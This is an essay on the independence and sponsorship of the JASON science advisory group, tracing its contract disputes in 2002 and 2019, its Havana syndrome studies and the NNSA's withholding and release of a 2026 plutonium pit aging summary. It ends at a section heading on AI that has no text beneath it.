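In 2001 JASON's main sponsor was still the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for its first studies under an earlier name. Late that year DARPA insisted that JASON admit three new members, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet business and one from a computer firm, and the third was a Washington-area engineer. JASON members would not name them to reporters.

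JASON turned down all three candidates, and DARPA then cancelled the group's contract. Members interviewed for *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002) said candidates needed significant research achievements, tenure at a research university and the willingness to give up much of every summer.

DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to discuss the dispute, but his spokeswoman, Jan Walker, said JASON had been very valuable during the Cold War, when it worked on physics-heavy problems such as detecting submarines. Much of the development of new technology had since moved to computing, she said, but JASON had chosen to remain a physics group instead of following DARPA's needs.

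Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist and JASON member, replied that nearly 40 per cent of the members had doctorates in other fields, including computer science, biology and chemical engineering. JASON had also written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. JASON was therefore no longer only a group of physicists, but Block did not answer Walker's complaint about computing, because he did not say how many members were computer scientists. JASON had been slow to broaden once before. According to Nature, DARPA had moved into materials and computer science by the early 1970s, and JASON began adding people from outside physics only "after some acrimony".

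JASON's standards also ruled out almost everyone from industry, including computer experts, because company executives rarely hold tenure. If DARPA was right that it needed expertise from Silicon Valley, the rules excluded people who could have provided it, but they also excluded people whose employers might profit from the advice.

The argument for letting JASON choose its own members concerned the group's independence, not the merits of the three candidates. Representative Rush Holt wrote to senior members of the House that letting the Pentagon choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice", in a letter reproduced in FYI's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). Several JASON members suspected that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. Three people among about 50 could not have dictated its findings,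 but if DARPA had won those seats by threatening to withdraw its money, it could have asked for more the next year.

Congressional staff told Physics Today that many people thought DARPA's decision was politically motivated, and Puzzanghera noted that JASON findings conflicted with the Bush administration's positions on missile defence and a possible return to nuclear testing. Neither offered direct evidence of a political motive. John Marburger, who directed the White House science office, publicly praised JASON during the dispute, and the Pentagon soon rescued the group, so the administration as a whole was probably not campaigning against it.

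DARPA's threat was serious because JASON's money from other agencies also came through its DARPA contract. Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* put the group's annual budget at $1.5 million from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies. DARPA therefore supplied about two-fifths of the money, but cut off all of it when it cancelled the contract.

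After many calls and e-mails within the Pentagon, the office of the Secretary of Defense asked the research and engineering office, which oversaw DARPA, to consider whether JASON was worth keeping. Physics Today reported that the research and engineering office signed a $3.3 million contract on 10 May 2002, running to the end of the year. MITRE continued to manage the group. JASON had lost some months of work, including studies related to counterterrorism, but it kept its summer session and its right to choose its members. DARPA seems to have dealt with the group again later, since it refused in 2019 to release a 2016 JASON report on space weapons.

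When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become JASON's head in 2011, he planned to list the members' areas of expertise and ask regular sponsors which ones they needed most. By then only half the members were physicists. A sponsor could ask for more computer scientists, for example, but JASON would still decide which ones to invite.

### Spring 2019, from cancellation to rescue

The research and engineering office that saved JASON in 2002 dropped it in 2019, when Michael Griffin headed the office as an under secretary of defense. JASON's five-year contract was due to expire on 31 March. An official told Aftergood that the Pentagon had begun replacing the contract the previous November, had invited bids and had expected to announce a winner in mid-March.

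On Thursday 28 March, three days before the contract expired, the Pentagon's contracting office wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition. The contracting office explained that Griffin's office now needed one study instead of several, so a new multi-study contract "does not make economic sense at this time" (quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*). The remaining study was about electronic warfare (Leone 2019, *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA*). MITRE took the letter as an instruction to stop supporting JASON. A separate order that paid for running the group lasted until 30 April.

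The decision became public on 9 April, at a hearing of the House subcommittee that oversees nuclear weapons. Chairman Jim Cooper asked NNSA head Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. She knew only that something was happening and had asked her staff to find out more. Her agency was planning three JASON studies, on plutonium aging, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. The Pentagon had evidently not worked out with her what would happen to the studies.

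Over the next two days, Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb explained the decision. She told Defense One that the office had not terminated its contract, which had expired. In Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), she added that the Pentagon still wanted independent technical advice and that the change made "the most economic sense for the department". The Pentagon could still buy single studies from JASON, but other contractors could bid for them.

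Babb's reason makes sense for an office that wanted only one study, but less sense for the government as a whole, since the NNSA alone wanted three. The possible saving was also small. Levinson estimated in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that spending on JASON averaged $6.6 million a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of that, the amount would have been less than 0.01 per cent of the $104 billion it was requesting for research and engineering.

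Aftergood suspected another motive. He told WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* that JASON offered "the opposite of cheerleading" and that the Pentagon might no longer want to pay for it. He had no document showing this, and the official who explained the contract to him did not know why the Pentagon had cancelled the competition. A former intelligence official told Defense News that people outside the government were imagining a hidden purpose. This official had come across a JASON study only once in more than ten years of intelligence work, and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, thought cutting off scientific expertise was a problem, but asked who had used JASON's studies and whether policymakers could understand them.

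### Why every agency's work stopped

The NNSA and other agencies still had questions for JASON and money to pay for studies, but they had been ordering those studies under the Pentagon's agreement with MITRE. When that agreement lapsed, they had no quick way to place new orders. The Pentagon's attempt to replace it had already taken more than four months, and JASON's summer session was less than three months away.

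An agency could not easily have kept the group going by buying one study directly. Someone familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not operate on one. Judging from later prices, one study would probably not have covered the fixed cost of managing the group. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* lists six orders from June 2022 at about $205,000 each under the contract that MITRE won in 2021, which looks like a standard price for a study. The first order under that contract, for $30.7 million, was probably for managing the group over five years. If so, a year's management cost about as much as 30 studies, and JASON needed either many customers or a sponsor willing to cover most of its fixed costs.

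The NNSA offered to sponsor JASON on 25 April, five days before the money ran out. According to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), the new contract would resemble the Pentagon's but last only eight months, from 1 June to the end of January, so that JASON could look for a permanent sponsor. The group had until 11 May to accept. It was unclear how MITRE would pay for JASON in May.

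On 3 May, 28 members of Congress wrote to Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense. Leone (2019), in *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*, reported that most were Democrats, but that the group included Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican whose district contained a nuclear weapons plant. The members praised the NNSA, asked whether the plutonium study would finish on time, and urged Shanahan to find JASON a permanent home. They suggested Griffin's office, the NNSA or the Pentagon's office for acquisition and sustainment, which buys and maintains military equipment. The Federation of American Scientists quoted these suggestions and thought it pointless to force JASON on an office that did not want its advice.

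MITRE signed the NNSA contract on 6 June. NNSA later extended the contract and had committed $12 million to it by the time it ended in March 2021, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*.

The rescue put JASON in an awkward position because it now depended on the NNSA to stay open while reviewing the agency's research on how plutonium pits age. At the time, the NNSA was asking Congress to pay for new factories to make pits. In its letter of November 2019, JASON criticised the NNSA for giving plutonium aging too little priority. This is some evidence that the group had not become timid, although readers cannot compare the letter with its secret appendix.

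### What Congress required

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which President Trump signed on 20 December 2019. In Section 222, *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (U.S. Congress, 2019), Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to "seek to engage" JASON's members "on an ongoing basis" for advice on science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". The section defines neither kind of threat, and its wording is broad enough to cover dangerous AI systems, but it does not oblige any agency to ask JASON about them.

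Congress moved responsibility from Griffin's office to acquisition and sustainment, and gave the Pentagon 120 days to seek an arrangement. Other agencies could order studies under it, but had to pay the full cost plus a proportionate share of the overhead. The Pentagon had to report to the defence committees every March on its spending and JASON's studies.

The main protection was that the Secretary would have to notify the committees, send them a report and wait 180 days before terminating the arrangement. The report had to cover JASON's recent studies and costs, the effect of losing the group, and where and at what price the Pentagon could get comparable advice. If that rule had applied to the letter of 28 March 2019, JASON could have worked until 24 September, well past the end of its summer session.

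But the rule may not have applied. It covers a decision to "terminate" the arrangement, and in 2019 the Pentagon let a contract expire and cancelled the competition for the next one. Babb had insisted that this was not a termination. An official who wanted to drop JASON again could make the same argument, though the committees could reply that letting the contract lapse is hard to reconcile with a duty to seek advice on an ongoing basis.

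The same act also called for JASON assessments of electronic warfare programmes, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted, and of the W87-1, a planned warhead for land-based missiles. Congress set some of the warhead study's questions rather than letting the NNSA decide whether to ask them. Defense Daily reported that the study had to cover risks to certification and the need for planned upgrades.

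The Pentagon did little at first to show that it wanted JASON back. It requested no money for the group in fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for overhead and the final authorisation bill kept that amount, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money. In late November 2020, about seven months after the 120 days had run out, the Pentagon confirmed that it would hold a competition to manage JASON.

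### The contract since 2021

The competition was for the contract to manage JASON, so scientists outside the group could not bid to replace its members. On 23 December 2020 the Pentagon invited bids only from non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres (HigherGov, *JASON Recompete*, 2020). MITRE was the only bidder, and in March 2021 it won a contract worth up to $47 million. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by Defense Daily, assigned the contract to acquisition and sustainment.

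| Period | Office holding the contract | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Until early 2002 | DARPA | $1.5 million a year from DARPA, plus money from other agencies |
| From May 2002 | Pentagon research and engineering | $3.3 million for the rest of 2002 |
| March 2014 to March 2019 | Pentagon research and engineering | $34.4 million committed |
| June 2019 to March 2021 | NNSA | $12 million committed |
| From March 2021 | Pentagon acquisition and sustainment | Up to $47 million |

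Public records are less clear about who ultimately paid. Levinson found that the Pentagon supplied all the money spent under the contract from 2014 to 2018. After the NNSA took over, he found, most of the money came from the Department of Energy. But Defense One reported that other agencies had been funding their own studies through the earlier contract. Both accounts could be right if those agencies sent their money to the Pentagon, which then appeared in the records as the buyer.

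By early 2026, the Pentagon had used 98 per cent of the 2021 contract's ceiling and had extended the deadline for placing orders from 31 March to 27 August, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts. HigherGov lists research and engineering as the office responsible, which contradicts the Pentagon's 2021 announcement, but the discrepancy may only reflect how the database labels offices. HigherGov (2026) also records a separate order that pays MITRE up to $7.0 million to manage JASON until the end of February 2027.

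In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for organisations that could do the work next, and asked them to reply by 4 June (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, 2026). None of these notices names a successor contract. They show that JASON had money for its management into 2027, but not how agencies would order new studies after August 2026.

### What sponsors could still control

The Pentagon has more direct power over panels it sets up itself than over JASON. In early 2026 it merged the Defense Science Board, which had advised it since 1956, with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists complained that the Trump administration was putting political allies and people with doubtful qualifications on another Pentagon panel, the Defense Business Board. The Pentagon cannot merge JASON into another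 body or appoint its members, but JASON's sponsors had four other means of controlling it during the disputes of 2002 and 2019.

- **Money.** DARPA and Griffin's office could each stop the whole group's work by giving up one contract. Before a termination, section 222 requires the Pentagon to give the defence committees notice and a report, which may be classified. The section also opens the contract to other agencies. It does not require the Pentagon to order any studies, and it may not prevent the Pentagon from letting a contract expire.

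- **Membership.** DARPA tried to buy seats with its contract. Section 222 calls JASON "independent" and "private" but contains no rule about who chooses its members, so a future sponsor could repeat DARPA's demand. The government can also keep out a scientist whom JASON has chosen, by refusing a clearance.

- **Questions.** Griffin's office wanted an answer on electronic warfare and nothing else. Under section 222 other agencies can ask their own questions even when the Pentagon has none, and Congress can require a study, as it did for the W87-1. JASON still cannot start a secret study that no agency or committee wants.

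- **Access.** Neither dispute was about what JASON was allowed to see, and Congress did not address it. The agency that orders a study still decides which secret material the reviewers need. It also keeps its say over the release of the report, and the government can still revoke a member's clearance.

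## 2018 to 2026: cleared and uncleared panels on Havana syndrome

From late 2016, American officials in Havana reported sudden noises or pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating. Colleagues in other countries later reported similar episodes, and the condition became known as Havana syndrome. Between 2018 and 2022, four expert panels studied its possible causes for the government. Three could read secret material and the other had more limited information, which allows a rough comparison of cleared and uncleared review.

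### JASON and the crickets

In 2018 the State Department asked JASON for a quick assessment of what could have produced the sounds and other sensations in Cuba. JASON finished its report, *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018), that November, and it was classified Secret. The released text does not name the members who wrote it. They had two days of briefings, an interview with one embassy employee, published and unpublished medical data, and eight recordings.

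JASON concentrated on two phone videos in which one employee had recorded the noise. The noise faded when the employee closed the kitchen's back door, which suggested that it was ordinary sound from outside. A video call and the household Wi-Fi worked normally during the noise. JASON also modelled what a phone would record if strong radio pulses interfered with its circuits, and the result did not resemble the videos.

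The noise consisted of rapid, regular pulses. JASON compared their rate and pitch with recordings of insects and machines that it found online. The robust conehead, a katydid, matched well but was not known to live in Cuba. The Indies short-tailed cricket does live there, and a University of Florida recording of one matched in detail once JASON allowed for echoes in the room. Worn bearings in a pump or a concrete vibrator also sounded similar.

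JASON had high confidence that the recorded sounds were consistent with insect noise and were not produced by radio pulses acting on the phone. It had medium-to-low confidence that bearings might be responsible. It called the cricket the "most likely" source but did not claim to have identified the exact species. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the report, overstated the finding when it wrote that JASON had "high confidence" in that species.

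The cricket did not explain the illness, since only one recording was made as someone's symptoms began and some patients had heard nothing. JASON thought psychological effects might explain important parts of the injuries. But it noted that 10 of 21 patients in a published study had abnormal reflex eye movements, which made a harmful exposure more likely, although the study had no control group. JASON also could not rule out that an adversary had used harmless sounds to hide another way of making people ill.

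The State Department released a heavily redacted version of JASON's report in 2021, after BuzzFeed News filed a FOIA request. James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favoured the microwave explanation, then replied that a normal recorder cannot pick up "microwave sound", the sensation of sound that pulsed microwaves produce inside the head (the Frey effect). If he is right, nothing recorded on a phone could have come from a real case. JASON could still be correct about what made the recorded noise, but the recordings could not show what happened to people who heard microwave sound.

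### The National Academies committee

The State Department also commissioned the National Academies' *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020). David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine and microbiology, chaired the committee, which had 19 members according to Mother Jones' *Finally, Some More Science Might Explain Those Mysterious “Microwave Attacks”* (2020). The committee looked at cases among staff in Havana and Guangzhou, China.

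The committee thought many of the distinctive early symptoms were consistent with directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy (short bursts of radio waves or microwaves). In a passage quoted by Microwave News (2020), it called this "the most plausible mechanism", especially for patients with those symptoms. BuzzFeed News reported that officials replied that "consistent with" allows a cause to be plausible without attributing the symptoms to it.

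The committee's report was public, but the committee had not seen everything. According to Federal News Network, it asked for further investigation by people with clearances and "full access to all relevant information." The Academies told BuzzFeed News that the committee never received JASON's report, although the same department had commissioned both reports. The department would not explain why the committee did not receive it.

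### JASON's second study

By 2021, staff around the world had reported nearly 200 incidents, and the State Department asked JASON to look again. JASON's *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2022), first issued in October 2021, has two classified appendices. A redacted version of the rest is public.

JASON found ordinary explanations for 85 to 90 per cent of the incidents, such as noisy appliances or a cold. That left 20 to 30 cases. JASON worked out from these cases, and from patterns across all the reports, that a weapon would have to work through walls from tens of metres away, affect an area of a few square metres, and leave phones and televisions running.

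Sound, ionizing radiation and most radio frequencies failed these tests. JASON set limits on beam strength for the remaining band, 500 megahertz to 30 gigahertz. Pulses above about 30 watts per square centimetre would disrupt household electronics, and pulses below about 1 watt had no documented health effects. The average also had to stay below about 0.1 watts, or the victim would feel heat, so a 30-watt beam could be on for only about 0.3 per cent of the time. JASON knew of no published evidence that such pulses cause lasting damage. It called pulsed radio waves an unlikely explanation but did not rule them out.

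JASON also tested whether ordinary illness could account for the unexplained cases. One candidate was vestibular migraine, which causes dizziness and often strange sounds or pressure in the ear. About one person in a hundred develops it. If first attacks are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 50, the number to expect each year among 11,000 civilian staff overseas is

(0.01 / 30) × 11,000 ≈ 3.7

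JASON rounded slightly differently and got 3.5. There had been about five unexplained cases a year, so migraine might account for many of them worldwide. But at a post of 100 people, such as Havana, migraine would produce one first attack in 30 years, so it could not explain a cluster there. JASON added that many other uncommon illnesses could each start a cluster, and that worried colleagues might then report similar symptoms. The chance of some odd cluster somewhere is therefore much higher than the chance of a migraine cluster in Havana.

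The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave JASON preliminary results for 65 patients, in which JASON found "no compelling evidence" of traumatic brain injury. JASON also wrote that it was "not possible to conclude" that deliberate attacks had caused physical harm, but that it could not rule out harassment with unpleasant sounds or pressure.

### The intelligence agencies' panel

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the CIA set up their own panel. ODNI's *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents* describes the members as experts from inside and outside the government but does not name them. The panel received more than 1,000 classified documents and dozens of briefings, and some patients shared their medical records.

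In 2022 the panel found that pulsed electromagnetic energy, particularly at radio frequencies, "plausibly explains" the core features of the incidents, although information was missing. It considered ultrasound plausible only at close range. The panel concluded that psychological and social factors alone could not explain the core features. Like JASON, it dismissed ionizing radiation, audible sound and long-range ultrasound. ODNI published these findings and an executive summary.

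| Panel | Information it had | View of pulsed radio-frequency energy | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2018 | Eight recordings, briefings, one interview, some medical data | Highly unlikely to explain both the recorded and perceived sounds | Redacted report, in 2021 |
| National Academies, 2020 | Limited, without JASON's report | Most plausible mechanism, especially for cases with distinctive early symptoms | Report, in December 2020 |
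| JASON, 2021 | Nearly 200 case files, summary medical data, secret material | Unlikely but not ruled out | Redacted report |
| Intelligence panel, 2022 | More than 1,000 classified documents, patients' accounts and records | Plausible, with gaps in the information | Findings and executive summary |

### Official assessments up to late 2026

ODNI had not asked its panel who might be responsible. The intelligence agencies studied that question separately and reported in 2023 that they could not link any case to a foreign adversary. They attributed the symptoms mainly to existing conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors, according to The Week's *Havana Syndrome not caused by foreign adversaries, energy weapons, or aliens*. Popular Science's *US intelligence* reported that analysts had found no common pattern among the cases and no forensic or location data pointing to an attacker.

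In January 2025 the agencies again judged foreign involvement very unlikely. Two of them partly dissented, saying there was a roughly even chance that an adversary had developed technology that could cause such symptoms, according to the Ukrainian outlet NV's *У США знову заговорили про російський слід у справі Гаванського синдрому*.

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments in June 2026. Her office said that they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study (Lillis, 2026, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*). Outsiders cannot check the first two charges without seeing the secret intelligence and analysis. The withdrawal removed the government's stated view that foreign involvement was unlikely, but did not replace it or name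 a culprit.

The patient advocate lenbermd (2026) noted in *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment* that Gabbard did not withdraw the 2022 panel's report or set a date for a new assessment. The blog identifies the flawed study as one that NIH published in 2024. JASON had used preliminary NIH results, probably from the same project, so the criticism could also affect its finding on brain injury, but not its calculations about radio waves.

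The Pentagon now treats directed energy as a threat. In July 2026 it renamed its investigating unit the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team and announced payments of nearly $3 million to affected staff, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). The new name assumes a cause that no published assessment has established, nor do the payments establish one. In October The New York Times' *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026) reviewed a book by two CBS journalists who argue that Russian agents carried out attacks and that the American government hid the evidence. The Canadian government, whose diplomats in Havana also fell ill, still maintains there is no evidence of a foreign actor, according to Legal 500's *Havana Syndrome* (2026), an article by the diplomats' lawyer.

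### What access to secrets added

Access to secret material does not explain why the panels disagreed. JASON's second panel and the intelligence panel both had such access and worked within months of each other, but they differed about radio-frequency energy. The intelligence panel's view was closer to that of the Academies committee, which had seen much less. In 2019, two academics without JASON's files reached the same conclusion as JASON about the noises, using a recording that the Associated Press had provided, according to BuzzFeed News.

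The dispute about microwaves seems to depend mostly on whether pulses too weak to warm the skin can do lasting harm, which scientists can study openly. JASON gave great weight to the lack of any documented mechanism, while the intelligence panel called the microwave explanation plausible despite the gaps. A biophysicist without a clearance can test JASON's limits on beam strength and propose experiments.

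Secret information matters more for deciding whether anyone has such a weapon and has used it. Outsiders can calculate what the weapon would need, but they cannot read intelligence about foreign laboratories or see everything that sensors at embassies recorded. The partial dissent of January 2025 was about this kind of question.

A clearance also did not give JASON all the evidence it wanted. In 2021 JASON picked out 29 people with similar experiences and asked for their medical data, but received data for only 6, because the others had not consented to share it. It did not see the patients' brain scans either, and had to rely on what NIH told it about the scans.

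The comparison has other weaknesses. JASON's first study covered Cuba and dealt mainly with sounds, while its second covered reports from many countries. Staff had submitted some of those reports only after officials asked them to report anything unusual. JASON acknowledged that if a few people had really been injured, a larger number of unrelated illnesses could have hidden the evidence. The panels might have disagreed even with the same access.

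The harm from the delay is clearer. JASON's first report stayed secret for almost three years, and a 2019 internal FBI report that suggested "social contagion" became public only in 2024, according to The New York Times. In December 2020 the public could read the Academies' case for microwaves but neither of these more sceptical reviews. Relman's committee had no chance to answer JASON's analysis, and Lin could not publicly challenge it until 2021.

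Part of that analysis did not depend on secret information. JASON had suggested playing ultrasonic bat calls near the noise to see whether it stopped, since many insects react to bats. It had also suggested searching for cricket burrows after dark. The State Department could probably have published those ideas in 2018, along with the comparison to the University of Florida's cricket, without identifying anyone who had fallen ill.

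## 2026: the plutonium summary that was withheld and then released

In July 2026 the NNSA withheld a JASON summary on how plutonium pits age. The agency was citing pit aging as a reason to build new factories. The summary contained nothing classified, so the NNSA lacked the legal reason the State Department had for withholding JASON's first report on Havana syndrome, which was classified. The NNSA released the summary about three weeks later, and both opponents and supporters of the factories could quote parts of it in their favor.

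### Why the age of a pit matters

In a hydrogen bomb, conventional explosives compress a plutonium pit and start a chain reaction. The energy from this first stage, the primary, compresses the second stage, which supplies most of the energy of a large bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explained that the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, so an old pit might reduce the primary's performance margin.

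The metal also partly repairs this damage. Raymond Jeanloz, who belonged to JASON when it studied pits in 2006, said that something makes the metal "almost as good as new" over 10 or 20 years or more (quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2024). Counting the atoms that have decayed is therefore not enough to determine a pit's condition.

The United States made nearly all the pits in its stockpile between 1978 and 1989, and has made very few since. The NNSA plans to produce at least 80 a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Its working estimate for the Savannah River plant alone is $25 billion (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). The NNSA expects to finish that plant between late 2031 and mid-2035.

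Frank von Hippel of Princeton University said the figure of 80 came from dividing 4,000 pits by 50 years. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), he asked why the country needed so many when it had deployed fewer than 2,000. A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on pit lifetimes. If the country wants to replace N pits, the youngest of them made in 1989, before any is older than L years, and starts steady production in year s, it must make each year

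N / (1989 + L − s)

Replacing 4,000 pits starting in 2030 would require about 103 new pits a year if pits last 80 years, and 68 a year if they last 100. Replacing 2,000 pits that last 100 years would require 34 a year. Waiting until 2050 to start replacing 4,000 pits with a 100-year lifetime would raise the rate from 68 to 103. Long lifetimes give the government time, but the size of the arsenal affects the required production rate at least as much.

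The calculation leaves out the possibility of reusing some of the country's more than 15,000 existing pits in rebuilt weapons. In a 2026 draft environmental statement, quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), the NNSA rejected relying on reuse alone, partly because stored pits age too. It also said it needed more production capacity to "mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging". Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 2021 that nobody could prove that old pits would fail or that they would work, and that making new ones would take the question "off the table".

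The programme has reasons besides aging. The new pits are meant for the next generation of land-based and submarine missiles, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026). If the government wants those warheads regardless of the old pits' condition, findings about aging can't settle whether to build the factories.

### The 2019 letter

The Senate committee that requested JASON's 2019 study had asked for an estimate of "minimum and likely lifetimes" for pits in current warheads, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018). JASON gave no lifetimes in its public letter. It found no impending problem, criticised the laboratories' slow progress on aging, and called for research into how long pits would take to degrade unacceptably.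 Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland inferred that earlier research had not answered that question.

JASON nevertheless urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". It argued publicly that rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that, even under the most favourable circumstances, the stockpile would by then include some 80-year-old pits. Reusing old pits in rebuilt primaries would not change the pits' age. JASON had not found that pits were failing, so it was recommending production as insurance.

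The letter listed other precautions. Changing the boost gas can increase a primary's margin, and the laboratories had done this or were doing it for the primaries in the stockpile. Modifying the explosive could help too, but JASON advised care because each change takes a weapon further from the designs that were tested. Keeping weapons of different types and ages would reduce the chance that one aging fault disabled them all.

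Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support its call for fast production. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), a trade newsletter, reported the call, telling readers that the Energy Department should "immediately begin building new infrastructure". Liang writes that the letter became part of the justification for the NNSA's production plans.

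The agency also increased its research. In 2021 it drew up a ten-year plan to study aging, at an estimated cost of about $1 billion, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. JASON later attributed the plan to signs of aging that researchers began to see after 2010, so JASON's criticism was at most one of the causes.

### What JASON found in 2026

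Congress ordered a full study in its energy spending act for fiscal 2024. The unclassified summary, JSR-25-03ESU, is dated 25 March 2026 and has two pages of text. JASON found that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed changes "do not call into question present weapons performance".

JASON was less certain about the future. It thought the NNSA was on track to produce updated assessments for each type of weapon by fiscal 2030, if it funded and scheduled the research properly. Much depends on a delayed facility for subcritical experiments, in which researchers compress plutonium with explosives without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. JASON wanted those experiments to start before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by fiscal 2035 at the latest. It also warned that some statistical analyses were "difficult, and risky", especially when they used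 old data collected for purposes other than studying aging, and asked for outside peer review before officials used such results in major decisions.

The summary again gave no pit lifetimes. JASON neither repeated nor withdrew its 2006 finding that most primaries had minimum lifetimes above 100 years, and it reported aging effects that tests before 2010 had not shown. A finding about present performance also does not establish how the same pits will perform in 2060. Nuclear Watch New Mexico therefore claimed too much when it took the summary to show "little, if any, change since 2006", and so did Savannah River Site Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) when it maintained that pits can still last 100 years or more.

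The most disputed sentence was JASON's main recommendation, that the NNSA and its laboratories "must prioritize" subcritical experiments, "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with future aging. Opponents stressed "may be needed". Tom Clements, the director of Savannah River Site Watch, argued that JASON had asked for manufacturing in 2019 but only for a capability in 2026, and he wanted the South Carolina plant put on hold. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, also noted that JASON no longer expressed the urgency it had in 2019. They argued that the study did not support making 80 pits a year, much less 205, the highest rate in the NNSA's draft environmental statement.

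A supporter of the factories can answer that "must prioritize" covers production as well as experiments. Clements wrote that JASON had not made new pit production the priority, but the "must prioritize" sentence makes production capability at least one of two priorities. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) reported that JASON had recommended continuing with plans to produce pits, and that a "key federal agency" did not share the critics' view.

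The opponents are right that the summary weakens the case for hurrying because of aging, but it does not support abandoning production. Its largest gap is that it does not specify a production rate. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) had proposed that Los Alamos demonstrate reliable production of 10 to 20 pits a year while the Savannah River plant was on hold. Both that output and 80 pits a year would count as a production capability.

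### From full redaction to release

The restriction limiting the summary to the NNSA and its contractors is dated 29 January 2026, almost two months before the summary itself. The NNSA therefore seems to have decided who could read the summary before JASON had finished it.

The agency was meanwhile inviting public comments on its draft environmental statement until 16 July. On 6 July, lawyers for groups that had sued over pit production demanded three documents before that deadline, including the JASON summary (Coghlan, 2026, *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period*). The lawyers wrote that the NNSA had not released the summary despite requests from members of Congress and under FOIA.

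On 15 July, the day before comments closed, the Union of Concerned Scientists published the response it had received from the NNSA to its FOIA request. The agency had blacked out both pages of text under exemption (b)(5), which covers deliberations, leaving only details such as the title, date, address and distribution restriction legible. Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the group, questioned whether the NNSA was suppressing analysis that ran counter to its programme. He said the agency had every interest in releasing the study if it supported the agency's position.

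On 7 August the NNSA released the full text of the summary, except for the name of JASON's contact. The sentences it had first withheld as deliberation included a definition of pit lifetime and a statement that radioactive decay can degrade a pit. The GAO had already made the point about decay publicly. By law, agencies are supposed to separate exempt material from the rest, as the Department of Energy (2019) noted in a decision about an earlier pit document. In that case the NNSA had withheld only portions of a cost estimate. With the JASON summary, the agency had a better argument for withholding the recommendations, which are advice, than for blacking out everything.

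The NNSA does not appear to have explained publicly why it withheld the summary or why it changed its mind. Clements (2026), in *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report Showing Plutonium Pit Aging*, credited the release to FOIA requests and a threatened lawsuit. The release came 22 days after the comment period closed. Clements filed a late comment on 13 August and asked the agency to accept other late comments. In 2006, by contrast, the NNSA itself announced JASON's findings on pit lifetimes on the day it sent the review to Congress.

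The full 2026 report is still secret. In late November the Department of Energy listed only the summary among the NNSA's frequently requested documents. Liang and, separately, Horwath (2026), in *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*, report that Nuclear Watch New Mexico is also suing for a different study, an internal departmental review of the pit programme that the Deputy Secretary of Energy ordered in August 2025. Requests for such documents can take years. Clements asked in July 2021 for the research plan on aging that JASON later assessed, and the NNSA (2024) sent its final response in April 2024.

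### Deliberation, technology and AI

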